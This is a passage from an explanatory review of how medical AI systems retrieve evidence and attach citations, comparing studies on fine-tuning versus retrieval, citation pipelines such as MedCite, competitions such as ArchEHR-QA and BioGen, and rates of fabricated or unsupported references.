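Developers can also teach a model about a subject by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example questions and answers. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and questions that patients might ask after surgery. On 120 relevant questions, the unmodified model answered 85.0% correctly, the fine-tuned model 90.8%, the model with retrieval 91.7% and a version with both 96.7%. Only the combination was significantly better than the unmodified model.

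The gap is much bigger in the study's overall scores, which were 68.0% for the unmodified model and 91.3% to 97.3% for the enhanced versions. But these scores include 30 questions unrelated to surgery, which the system was supposed to decline. The researchers told only the enhanced versions to decline such questions, and the unmodified model failed all 30. These questions were also in the data used to tune the enhanced versions. The 120 relevant questions are a fairer test, although 20 of them were emergencies for which the enhanced versions had scripted instructions.

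Accuracy is therefore not a strong reason to prefer retrieval to fine-tuning for this task. But retrieval is easier to keep current, because a hospital can replace an old discharge leaflet without retraining the model. It also lets readers open the source.

### When the conversation goes on

All these studies asked questions one at a time, but clinicians often ask several in a row. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, gave GPT-5 mini access to a European heart guideline and asked which drugs a patient should take to prevent clots after coronary bypass surgery. They ran the same query 100 times at each of several points in a simulated conversation. GPT-5, acting as judge, marked 5% of the answers as hallucinations when there were no earlier exchanges and 40% after ten exchanges on related topics. The rate then stayed between 37% and 44% in conversations of up to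 50 exchanges.

The likely cause was the search, which used the earlier conversation as well as the new question. With no earlier conversation, it found the guideline's recommendation of lifelong aspirin after bypass surgery. After ten exchanges, it returned advice for patients with a stent who also needed an anticoagulant.

However, GPT-5 checked whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, not whether the answer was true. In the published example, the answers before and after the ten exchanges both correctly recommend lifelong aspirin. The later answer also gives the guideline's grades for how strongly it recommends taking two antiplatelet drugs. Jung and colleagues call one of these grades incorrect, but GPT-5's explanation was only that the passages do not state them. The 40% is therefore a rate of unsupported answers, some of which may be true. It also comes from a single query,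 so the rate could be higher or lower for other questions.

Jung and colleagues recommend searching with only the latest question. This would fail for a follow-up such as "And when he turns 80?", which makes sense only with the earlier discussion of apixaban. A system could instead rewrite the follow-up as a complete question before searching. This would keep the drug and the patient's details but drop the rest of the conversation.

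### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the evidence is to find. Vollmer and colleagues searched one 156-page guideline, while Kim, Sohn and colleagues searched about 55 million articles and passages. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the correct section without a search, it scored 4.96 out of 5 for accuracy, with no hallucinations. A small collection is also easier to check for misleading documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that helpful documents often improved answers to health questions, but deliberately misleading ones could seriously disrupt even leading models.

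Tests on small collections can overstate the benefit of retrieval, though. Vollmer and colleagues took their reference answers from the guideline that the system searched, and Prabha and colleagues built theirs from the same materials as their system's document collection. Real users will ask questions that the collection can't answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024), an older study of general questions, found that models abstained less often when they had retrieved documents, and often hallucinated when those documents were insufficient.

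A collection may contain near-copies of the test cases. Yuan and colleagues checked for this in a task where the goal is to identify where in the brain a seizure began. A simple program that used the most similar labelled case scored 55.7 out of 100. Its score fell to 50.4 when the researchers kept identical descriptions together, so that a test case could not match its own copy, and to 49.0 when they did the same for cases from the same publication.

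Whether retrieval helps also depends on the kind of question. Medical exams and published cases mostly test established knowledge, which strong models have largely learned. Kim, Sohn and colleagues point out that such tests rarely include recent guideline changes, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's record. GPT-5.4's results therefore don't show that it can do without retrieval in a clinic. The researchers recommend comparing each system with the same model without retrieval, on questions typical of its intended use, and repeating the comparison whenever the model or the document collection changes.

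The studies used different tests for hallucination. Liu and colleagues counted claims that contradicted the package insert or accepted guidance, whereas Jung and colleagues counted claims that the retrieved passages did not support.

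## How are citations attached to claims and scored?

The apixaban answer has one citation after five claims, so a reader can't tell which of them it is meant to support. Citing each sentence separately makes checking easier, but the system has to find a suitable source for each one. It can choose the sources before, during or after writing, and the timing affects both the answer and the citations.

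### Citing from memory, while reading, afterwards or first

A model can write references from memory, without a search. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models from 2024. When asked whether obesity is related to cognitive decline, Llama 3 8B gave two references with nearly the same title but different authors, and the article did not exist. GPT-4o's references for that question were real, but everything it cited in the test dated from before 2018. This method takes few resources, but a reader must confirm that each reference exists before checking what it says.

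In a RAG system, the model can instead cite retrieved passages by number. The citations point to real documents, and the answer can draw on recent evidence. But a single search for the whole question may miss the source that a particular sentence needs. The model may also write from what it learned in training and then cite whichever passage fits. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in their own system in *Negation is Not Semantic*.

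Another option is to write the answer first and then search for support for each sentence. These searches are more specific, so they find support more often, but the evidence comes too late to improve the answer. They may also find a paper that seems to support a false sentence.

Finally, the system can select quotations first and build the answer around them. A reader can then compare the answer with the source word for word. Quotations rarely fit together smoothly, though, and even a genuine one may have little to do with the question.

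### MedCite: citing while reading, then searching again

MedCite combines inline citations with a second search:

1. It searches PubMed for the question and gives the model up to 32 documents.
2. The model writes an answer, citing these documents as it goes.
3. For each statement in the answer, the system searches PubMed again. BM25 finds a long list of candidates, and MedCPT re-ranks them and keeps the top three.
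4. A language model decides which of the three to cite for the statement.
5. The system merges the citations from both rounds and removes duplicates.

Wang and colleagues scored the result with two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support their statement. The table shows results for 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. Accuracy measures only whether the yes or no answer is correct.

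| Method | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Recall | Precision | GPT-4o: accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing while reading | 85.0% | 35.4% | 30.1% | 92.6% | 53.9% | 51.3% |
| Citing afterwards | 72.1% | 64.8% | 69.3% | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| MedCite | 85.0% | 74.9% | 69.5% | 92.6% | 84.9% | 84.5% |

(Two columns in the published table seem to be swapped for the first and last methods. The figures here follow the order that best fits the combined scores in the same table.)

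MedCite keeps the accuracy of answers based on retrieved documents and adds better citations, though not in every case. On PubMedQA, a set of questions based on research abstracts, the medical model UltraMedical had lower citation precision with MedCite (64.2%) than when adding citations after answering (72.8%), and MedCite also lowered its recall.

The second search improves recall, and the final selection improves precision. In a test with Llama 3 8B, searching again for each statement instead of choosing from the original documents raised recall from 54.7% to 65.7%. Having a language model select among the new results then raised precision from 47.7% to 61.0%, with almost no change in recall.

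Exact words matter in the second search. For a statement about the peptide chlorotoxin, searching by meaning returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin. In a test where the model wrote its answers from the correct documents, citation precision was 79.9% with BM25 alone and 66.8% with MedCPT alone.

More accurate answers can have worse citation scores. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B retrieved documents, its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, but citation recall fell from 59.1% to 49.0%, although the same search added the citations to both sets of answers. Citation scores measure whether sources support the statements in an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Answers written from memory may also contain more general statements, which are easier to support.

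One published example concerns whether the drug avelumab works for bladder cancer. The method that adds citations afterwards produced the claim that trials had shown better survival and response rates, and cited two papers, one of which is about Merkel cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Wang and colleagues still rate the claim as fully supported, because recall considers its citations together and the other paper is about the right disease. A clinician who opened only the Merkel cell paper would find evidence about the wrong patients. When the model cited only while reading, it cited a paper that did not mention FDA approval for a sentence about that approval. MedCite's second search found additional sources for the same sentence.

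The scores come from an automated judge, so Wang and colleagues compared several judges with medical doctors. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with one another | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SciFive-MedNLI, a medical entailment model | 0.26 | 0.19 |

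Wang and colleagues conclude that automated scores correlate well with expert judgement. That conclusion is generous, since even the best automated judges agreed with doctors less than doctors agreed with one another. The doctors also read only abstracts, so they could have marked a citation as unsupported when its support appeared in the full paper.

### Building an answer from a patient's own notes

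Quoting works best when the source is short and the reader needs to trace every fact, as with questions about a patient's record. ArchEHR-QA is a yearly competition for systems that answer such questions. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes its 120 cases, 100 of them for testing. Each case pairs a patient's question from a public health forum with an excerpt from a real, de-identified hospital note. Systems must answer in at most 75 words and cite the note's numbered sentences. Annotators labelled each sentence as essential to the answer, supplementary or irrelevant.

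In one case, a patient asks whether a procedure to clear the bile duct was the only cure. Of the eight sentences in the excerpt, 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential, and 2 and 8 are supplementary. A sample answer cites 1, 3, 7 and 8. Under strict scoring, only essential sentences count, so two of the four citations are correct (50% precision) and the answer cites two of the four essential sentences (50% recall). Lenient scoring also accepts supplementary sentences, so precision is 75% (three of four) and recall is still 50% (three of six).

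This score compares the cited sentence numbers with a key and doesn't test whether each sentence supports the claim it is cited for. For example, the same sample answer cites sentence 3 for the claim that the antibiotic Zosyn was not enough to flush out the stones. Sentence 3 mentions only pus in the bile duct and a recommendation to stay on Zosyn for at least a week.

*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system in which a language model, Gemma 3 27B, first picks the relevant sentences from the note. The model then drafts a template for the answer, and software inserts the chosen sentences word for word, with their numbers. If the result exceeds 75 words, the model rewrites it.

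The template can contain hallucinations even though the inserted sentences can't. One example answer says that surgeons performed an emergency repair "due to" what is described in three genuine quotations. The first two describe a ruptured aorta and the operation, but the third says that the wound is healing well, which cannot be a reason for the surgery. Kovács and colleagues note that the rewriting step also removes the guarantee of exact wording.

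KR Labs reports an overall score of 42.0, which averages citation accuracy and similarity to a reference text. The organisers' baseline, a larger model that wrote and cited its answer in one step, scored 30.7. The organisers later corrected the sentence labels and switched to answers written by clinicians as the reference, after which KR Labs scored 38.6 and the baseline 38.1. With the corrected labels, KR Labs cited 66.4% of the essential sentences and the baseline only 32.8%. But copying sentences exactly did not help KR Labs' system choose the right ones, as only 34.3% of its citations were to essential sentences, compared with 65.3% of the baseline's.

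Twenty of the 24 teams that described their systems selected evidence before writing, but this order isn't clearly better. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports a practical advantage from drafting the answer before identifying the evidence. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) explains that the 2026 competition scores evidence selection and answer writing separately. The competition also has a task in which systems link each sentence of a clinician's answer to the note sentences that support it, which comes closer to testing citation support.

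### Coverage, support rate and contradiction rate

The largest of these competitions covers published literature rather than patient notes. BioGen is part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its three citation measures come from Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*:

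- citation coverage = sentences with at least one supporting citation / all sentences
- citation support rate = supporting citations / all citations
- citation contradiction rate = contradicting citations / all citations

Suppose a system writes four sentences about apixaban and attaches six citations, labelled A to F:

| Sentence | Citations |
|---|---|
| 1. Apixaban lowers the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation. | A supports, B supports |
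| 2. The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily. | C supports |
| 3. Patients who meet two of three criteria take a lower dose. | D supports, E is neutral |
| 4. Raised creatinine alone is enough for the lower dose. | F contradicts |

Three of the four sentences have support, so coverage is 75%. Of the six citations, four support their sentence and one contradicts its sentence, so the support rate is 67% and the contradiction rate is 17%. None of these figures reflects that the false sentence is the one most likely to harm a patient.

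Some researchers count a sentence as covered if it has any citation, which would give this answer 100% coverage. Sahoo and colleagues, at GE HealthCare, used this looser definition while developing their system. Their GPT-4o prompt at first produced citations for only 50.6% of sentences. Coverage reached 100% after they added one worked example to the prompt and changed how the system re-ranked documents. A model told to cite every sentence can easily reach 100% coverage, whether or not the citations support the sentences.

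For part of the competition, experts labeled abstracts as supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant. Strict scoring counts only full support, while relaxed scoring also counts partial support. If citation E above gave partial support instead of being neutral, the support rate would be 67% under strict scoring and 83% under relaxed scoring.

Partial support is common in human writing as well. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a small language model that checked about 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines. It rated 24.4% as strongly supported by their source and another 29.8% as partially supported. Counting partial support raises the guidelines' support rate from 24% to 54%.

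### Experts and the automated judge disagree

Fifteen teams submitted 87 sets of results to BioGen in 2025, using a collection of 26.8 million PubMed abstracts. One of the two tasks was to answer 30 questions from members of the public in at most 250 words each, with up to three citations per sentence. Experts fully assessed 17 sets of answers. A Llama 3.3 model also judged the citations, using the automated framework described in *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026).

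Experts judged most of the answers acceptable, meaning that they at least partly answered the question. The citations varied far more:

| System | Coverage: experts | Coverage: judge | Support rate: experts | Support rate: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 73.8% | 74.2% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 87.6% | 98.8% | 79.0% | 98.2% |
| GE HealthCare, early entry | 50.1% | 73.6% | 51.7% | 94.4% |
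| Organisers' baseline | 38.4% | 55.8% | 45.0% | 77.8% |

According to the experts, the smaller UAmsterdam model had the highest support rate of the 17, and the larger one had the highest coverage. The smaller model would suit a clinician who plans to open one citation, and the larger one would suit someone who wants support for every sentence.

The automated judge gave all 17 systems higher support rates than the experts did, with an average of 89% compared with the experts' 63%. Gupta and colleagues observe that the two kinds of evaluation align, and the judge did give low scores to several weak systems. But it put GE HealthCare's early entry within four points of the best, while the experts rated it 41 points lower. Only 80% of that entry's answers were acceptable, the lowest share of the 17. Automated support rates are therefore not a good guide to how often a reader who opens a citation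 will find support.

### Finding papers that disagree

BioGen's other task gave systems 194 sentences from existing answers and asked for up to three new supporting papers and three contradicting ones for each. Contradicting papers had priority. In the automated evaluation, the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67.7 for supporting papers and 15.7 for contradicting ones. The system that did best on supporting papers scored 4.6 on contradicting ones.

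Experts checked one entry per team on ten of the questions and found a similar gap. Relaxed precision for supporting papers reached 68.3%, but the best precision for contradicting papers was 8.3%, from the organisers' baseline. Three of the eight systems found no contradicting paper that the experts accepted.

The scoring may exaggerate the difficulty. Many of the sentences come from expert-curated answers, so some may have no contradicting paper in the collection. As written, the recall formula gives such a sentence a score of zero whatever the system does.

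Contradicting papers are still hard to find, because a study that found no link between a blood marker and a disease matches a query roughly as well as one that found a link. Sahoo and colleagues compared search methods on a smaller collection of 5,183 abstracts. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the first result is correct, 1/2 if the first correct result is second, and so on, averaged over queries.

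| Search method | Supporting papers | Contradicting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Words (BM25) | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Meaning, with 25 reworded queries | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Meaning, with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Words, with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

Sahoo and colleagues' results suggest that most of the improvement in finding contradictions came from a filter that keeps only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of". They argue that matching words is better than searching by meaning, which loses negations, but the filter worked about equally well with either. A filter like this would miss contradictions without a negation, such as "the dose is 5 mg" and "the dose is 2.5 mg". In the competition itself, with millions of abstracts, their system's F1 score for contradicting papers was only 8.6.

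The usual citation measures don't penalise an answer for leaving out contrary evidence. BioGen's sample answer says that most studies link enlarged tonsils to misaligned teeth, then cites a study that found tonsil size was not a risk factor. Deleting the sentence about that study would make the answer one-sided without lowering its support rate, as long as the other citations were sound. Citing the study in the first sentence, to warn the reader, could even raise the contradiction rate.

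GE HealthCare's final entry shows how this can happen. Sahoo and colleagues ran out of time to add their search for contradicting papers to the system that wrote answers, so GPT-4o received only documents chosen for relevance. The automated judge gave the entry 98.8% for coverage and 0% for contradiction.

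## How often do cited sources support the claims?

Experts at the BioGen competition judged that 63% of an average system's citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Other studies report figures from 27% to almost 100%, partly because they count different failures. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. From a link, readers can often judge only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

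The usual baseline for measuring citation support is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues introduced in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). They put 800 medical questions to seven models and used a language model to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The rate for responses is higher partly because a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. The models tested are now old.

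### Wrong and invented references

Early chatbots often made up papers. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, 2024) tested whether three of them could find the studies behind 11 reviews of shoulder injuries. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%. A reference counted as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

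Newer models with web search seem more likely to attach the wrong identifier to a reference. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues in which three models wrote 270 cardiology reviews. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems with 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the problems were pure fabrications, while in 77% the PubMed identifier (PMID) belonged to a different article.

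A model can't infer a paper's PubMed identifier from a pattern, just as it can't infer a person's birthday in Kalai and colleagues' analysis. Because PubMed numbers its records largely in sequence, a plausible guess usually belongs to some real article, so it looks like a misattribution rather than a fabrication.

A wrong identifier doesn't show that a real paper was cited for claims it never made, which is how Yesil Science describes the new problem. If the title and authors are right, a reader can find the intended paper by searching for its title, and it may well support the claim. The wrong number does more damage when software uses it to fetch an abstract and display it beside the answer. A real difference in error rates between popular and niche topics is also quite possible, because the P value for that comparison was 0.052, just above the usual threshold for significance. The summary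 nevertheless concludes that popular topics are just as prone to errors as niche ones.

Shin and colleagues also tested an automated verifier based on "chain of verification", in which a language model checks a draft by working through a series of questions. On 270 references that experts had already assessed, it flagged 60 of the 62 bad ones, including every misattribution and fabrication. Its specificity of 98.6% implies that it wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound references. Because the test included only 62 bad references, the true detection rate could be as low as about 89%. False alarms would matter more in a bibliography with fewer bad references. If only 10 of 1,000 were bad, the verifier would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 14.

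Models still cite papers that don't exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used orthopaedic guidelines, reports that 195 of ChatGPT-5's 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated and fewer than half were correct in every detail. An earlier study of ChatGPT-4o mini found a fabrication rate of 7.9%, although with different prompts and guidelines.

Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, found a worse result in a much smaller test. They asked ChatGPT-5.3, with web search on, how to treat open fractures, and then asked for three PubMed references for each of its 15 topics. Of the 45 references, 11 were fully accurate, 19 existed but contained errors, and 15 matched no PubMed article. A single review article accounted for eight of the 11 accurate references, so ChatGPT cited at most four different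 papers correctly. All 30 references that existed were relevant to their topic. The test was one conversation, so the results are weak evidence of ChatGPT's average performance.

Asking for a fixed number of references may encourage invention, because the request doesn't let the model answer that it found only one. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten cardiology papers. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the 11th place in a list. Nine were in one emerging topic, for which the researchers wanted 22 papers. Rates also differ by system, from 2.9% to 36.8% across six medical research systems, according to a reader's review of Shi in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*.

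A reference that a search can't find may still be real. Kutluay and Kondil's 15 unmatched references could include books and guidelines, which PubMed may not list. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of orthodontic advice, therefore has a separate category for references that the databases do not return. Other citations are too vague to check. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify the document. Reviewers confirmed that all 47 references from the clinical search tool OpenEvidence existed, but they didn't test whether the papers supported the answers.

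Invented references also appear in the literature that agents search. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a separate audit in which the fabricated references were specific to the topic, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers. Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. An agent that takes a citation from a review's reference list without opening the cited paper could repeat an invented one.

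### Genuine sources that do not back the claim

Many citations to genuine sources fail a strict test of support. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four models answer 500 BioASQ questions from PubMed abstracts and cite the abstracts inline. They then used an entailment model, which classifies whether one text supports another, to check each cited abstract against the sentence citing it. With three or five abstracts per question, only 27% to 41% of these pairs passed. The rate fell further as the models received more abstracts, up to 15.

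When Ma and colleagues gave the models the correct documents, the answers improved but the citations did not improve substantially, so better search would not solve the citation problem. Much of it seems to lie in how models write and cite, which is harder for a developer to fix than the search.

A doctor would probably accept more than 27% to 41% of these citations. The medical entailment model that Wang and colleagues tested agreed poorly with doctors, though Ma and colleagues used a different model. Checking citations one at a time is also strict, because when a sentence combines facts from two papers, neither paper supports the whole sentence, even if the two together do.

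Judges also differ over how much inference to allow. For *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians assessed 300 cited claims that GPT-5.5 had also judged. The model and the physicians agreed on 91.3%, and most disagreements involved a single step of medical reasoning. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. One claim was that a patient with an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) of 72 needed no dose adjustment. The cited text warned against using the drug when the eGFR was below 30, but gave no other limit. It does not rule out a lower dose at 50 or 70, so a physician who accepts the claim must also rely on general knowledge.

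In the same test, the physicians found that 29.9% of the sampled claims lacked support in a version of the agent trained only on outcomes, compared with 5.2% in the full version, which was also trained for faithfulness to the evidence. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so neither figure is an overall rate. But the gap suggests that training can improve how a model cites, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that better documents alone don't improve citation.

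A working link is very weak evidence that a source supports the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as "deep research" agents, which run many web searches and write a long report with citations. The 130 queries covered general subjects, not medicine specifically. For each citation, the researchers checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Language models judged relevance and support.

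For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations were judged to support their claims. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its pages were relevant, yet only 47.7% of its citations were judged supportive. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, at 76.8%. A working link to a page about apixaban is therefore weak evidence that the page gives the dose stated in the answer.

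Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations with support | Claude Opus 4.6: citations with support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall in support to information overload, because the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Support also fell in VERICITE as models received more documents, which is consistent with that explanation.

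The scoring may exaggerate the decline. Onweller and colleagues applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so reports with more background or more of the model's own conclusions will have more failing sentences, even if the citation was not meant to cover them. The relevance judge also received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed facts further down, which would be a serious problem for long guidelines. The test counted a fact as unsupported if the judge was uncertain, so a score of 47.7% does not mean the other 52.3% of claims were false.

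### From a claim to a quotation that proves it

A quotation beside each claim would spare the reader from searching a long page. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could provide such quotations from four US guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from particular subsections, so the researchers knew the guidelines contained the answers.

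A language model chose the relevant sections by reading short summaries of them. It found the right section more often than BM25 or semantic search did, while returning fewer sections. All 14 models then received the same sections, so differences in retrieval could not affect the comparison. They were instructed to answer briefly and follow each clinical claim with a short, exact quotation from a section.

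Zhang and colleagues put every sentence that contained a checkable clinical claim through a series of tests:

1. Does a citation follow the claim? Each citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
2. Does the quotation appear in the cited section? Differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle were acceptable.
3. Do the quotations support the claim at least partly?
4. Do they support every point in it?

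Software compared the quotations with the guidelines. For the last two tests, a language model received only the question, the claim and its quotations. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each test and all the earlier ones. The last column also counts claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Cited | Quoted accurately | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a new search |
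|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

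Among the weakest models, GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where they covered only the last claim. Claude Haiku 4.5, also in this group, often wrote a summary without citations, and 31% of its quotations did not match the source.

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check for accurate copying, but its sentences contained details missing from the quotations. In one answer, it advised counselling a woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose but did not mention 12 weeks, so the claim counted as partly supported, although starting after 12 weeks is standard US advice.

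Long sentences explain some of this, because they contain more to support. Opus 5 wrote many more sentences of over 35 words than GPT-5.4 did, but it also scored lower than GPT-5.4 among sentences of similar length. Opus 5 gave about 1.6 quotations per claim, while GPT-5 mini, which had the best score, gave about 1.2, so the problem is more likely that Opus 5 chose quotations that covered the main point of a sentence but left out the details. The request for a *short* quotation may have encouraged this. When told that quotations must support every point, most models improved somewhat, but a gap remained.

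When Opus 5's quotations did not cover a detail in a claim, the evidence was usually elsewhere in the guideline sections it had read. The quotations fully supported 244 of its 658 claims and left out a detail in another 347. A language model searched the same sections again and found the missing evidence for 316 of those 347, which raised the number of fully supported claims to 560 (85.1%).

The remaining 98 claims deserve more attention from a clinician. Thirteen had no accurate quotation, and about 30 contained a detail that the new search could not find. The other 54 overstated the source: 40 made a recommendation sound stronger, nine extended it to more patients and five turned an association into a cause. Such claims made up 8.2% of Opus 5's total and 4.5% of GPT-5.4's, a much smaller gap than in full support. They are easy to miss because the quotation beside each one is about the right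 treatment and differs from the claim by only a word or two, such as "should" instead of "must".

A claim can be true even if its quotation supports only part of it. Only two of Opus 5's claims had accurate quotations that supported no part of them, and no quotation contradicted a claim. But the unsupported part can be important. Another model, GLM-5.2, gave dose ranges for two cholesterol-lowering statins, but its quotation mentioned only the drugs, not the doses.

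The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed well with two of the researchers on 70 sampled cases (kappa 0.86 and 0.81). However, the same model also selected the claims, searched for the missing evidence and was one of the 14 systems tested. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it favoured its own answers when they compared it with two other judges. They describe their setup as close to a best case, because every question had an answer in the guidelines. One of those guidelines dates from 2019, so a claim it fully supports may still be out of date.

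### Several papers from one trial

Three papers cited for the same claim may all report on the same patients, so they are not necessarily three separate pieces of evidence. A large trial usually produces a main report and further papers on subgroups, side effects or longer follow-up. ARISTOTLE, the trial that compared apixaban with warfarin in atrial fibrillation, has many such papers. An answer that cited three of them for one claim could have a citation support rate of 100%, even though the evidence came from a single trial.

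*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that verify medical claims detect when two papers report on the same trial. One of the claims to verify was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The researchers first gave the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

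GPT-5.5 chose ARISE every time it was asked directly which of the two papers came from an independent trial. But when it was asked in separate calls to assess the combined evidence for the claim, it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation all five times. It made the same mistake on asthma and kidney disease, for a total of 15 out of 15 calls. It did not make this mistake with exact copies of a report. The 15 calls are repeats of only three clinical cases, so they show that the behaviour is consistent in those cases but not how common it is.

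GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise that two papers reported on the same trial, but did not take this into account when weighing the evidence. Krishna and colleagues then gave models the trial identifiers and told them to combine evidence by trial. On two further claims, about HIV and lung cancer, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five calls to none, and it still counted independent trials as additional evidence. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the error in every call.

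Developers could have software group papers by trial registration number before the model sees them, rather than rely on the model to do it. Papers without a registration number would need another method, such as comparing authors, sites and dates. The agent could then tell the clinician, for example, that it found three papers from one trial. Human reviewers already link multiple reports of one study, following the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for systematic reviews.

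### When the source supports the claim but did not produce it

A citation can be real, relevant and fully supportive even if the model got the claim elsewhere. For example, a model might learn the apixaban dosing rule in training, write "5 mg twice daily" from memory, and then cite the drug label because the search returned it. The label supports the claim, but the model would have written the same sentence without it.

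Some systems write a claim first and then look for a source to cite, as Wang and colleagues' MedCite does with its second search. Models that cite while reading may also write claims first and match them to sources afterwards, since GPT-4o often stated facts that the search had missed in Kim, Sohn and colleagues' audit. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the second search found the 12-week detail in a section that Opus 5 had read, so the model could have taken it from there, but it may have known it already.

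Whether the agent took a dose from the cited drug label or from memory hardly matters to a clinician checking a single claim, because the label supports the dose either way. It matters more to a hospital that expects the agent to follow its documents. If the dosing rule changed and the hospital replaced the label, an agent that wrote from memory could repeat the old dose and cite the new label.

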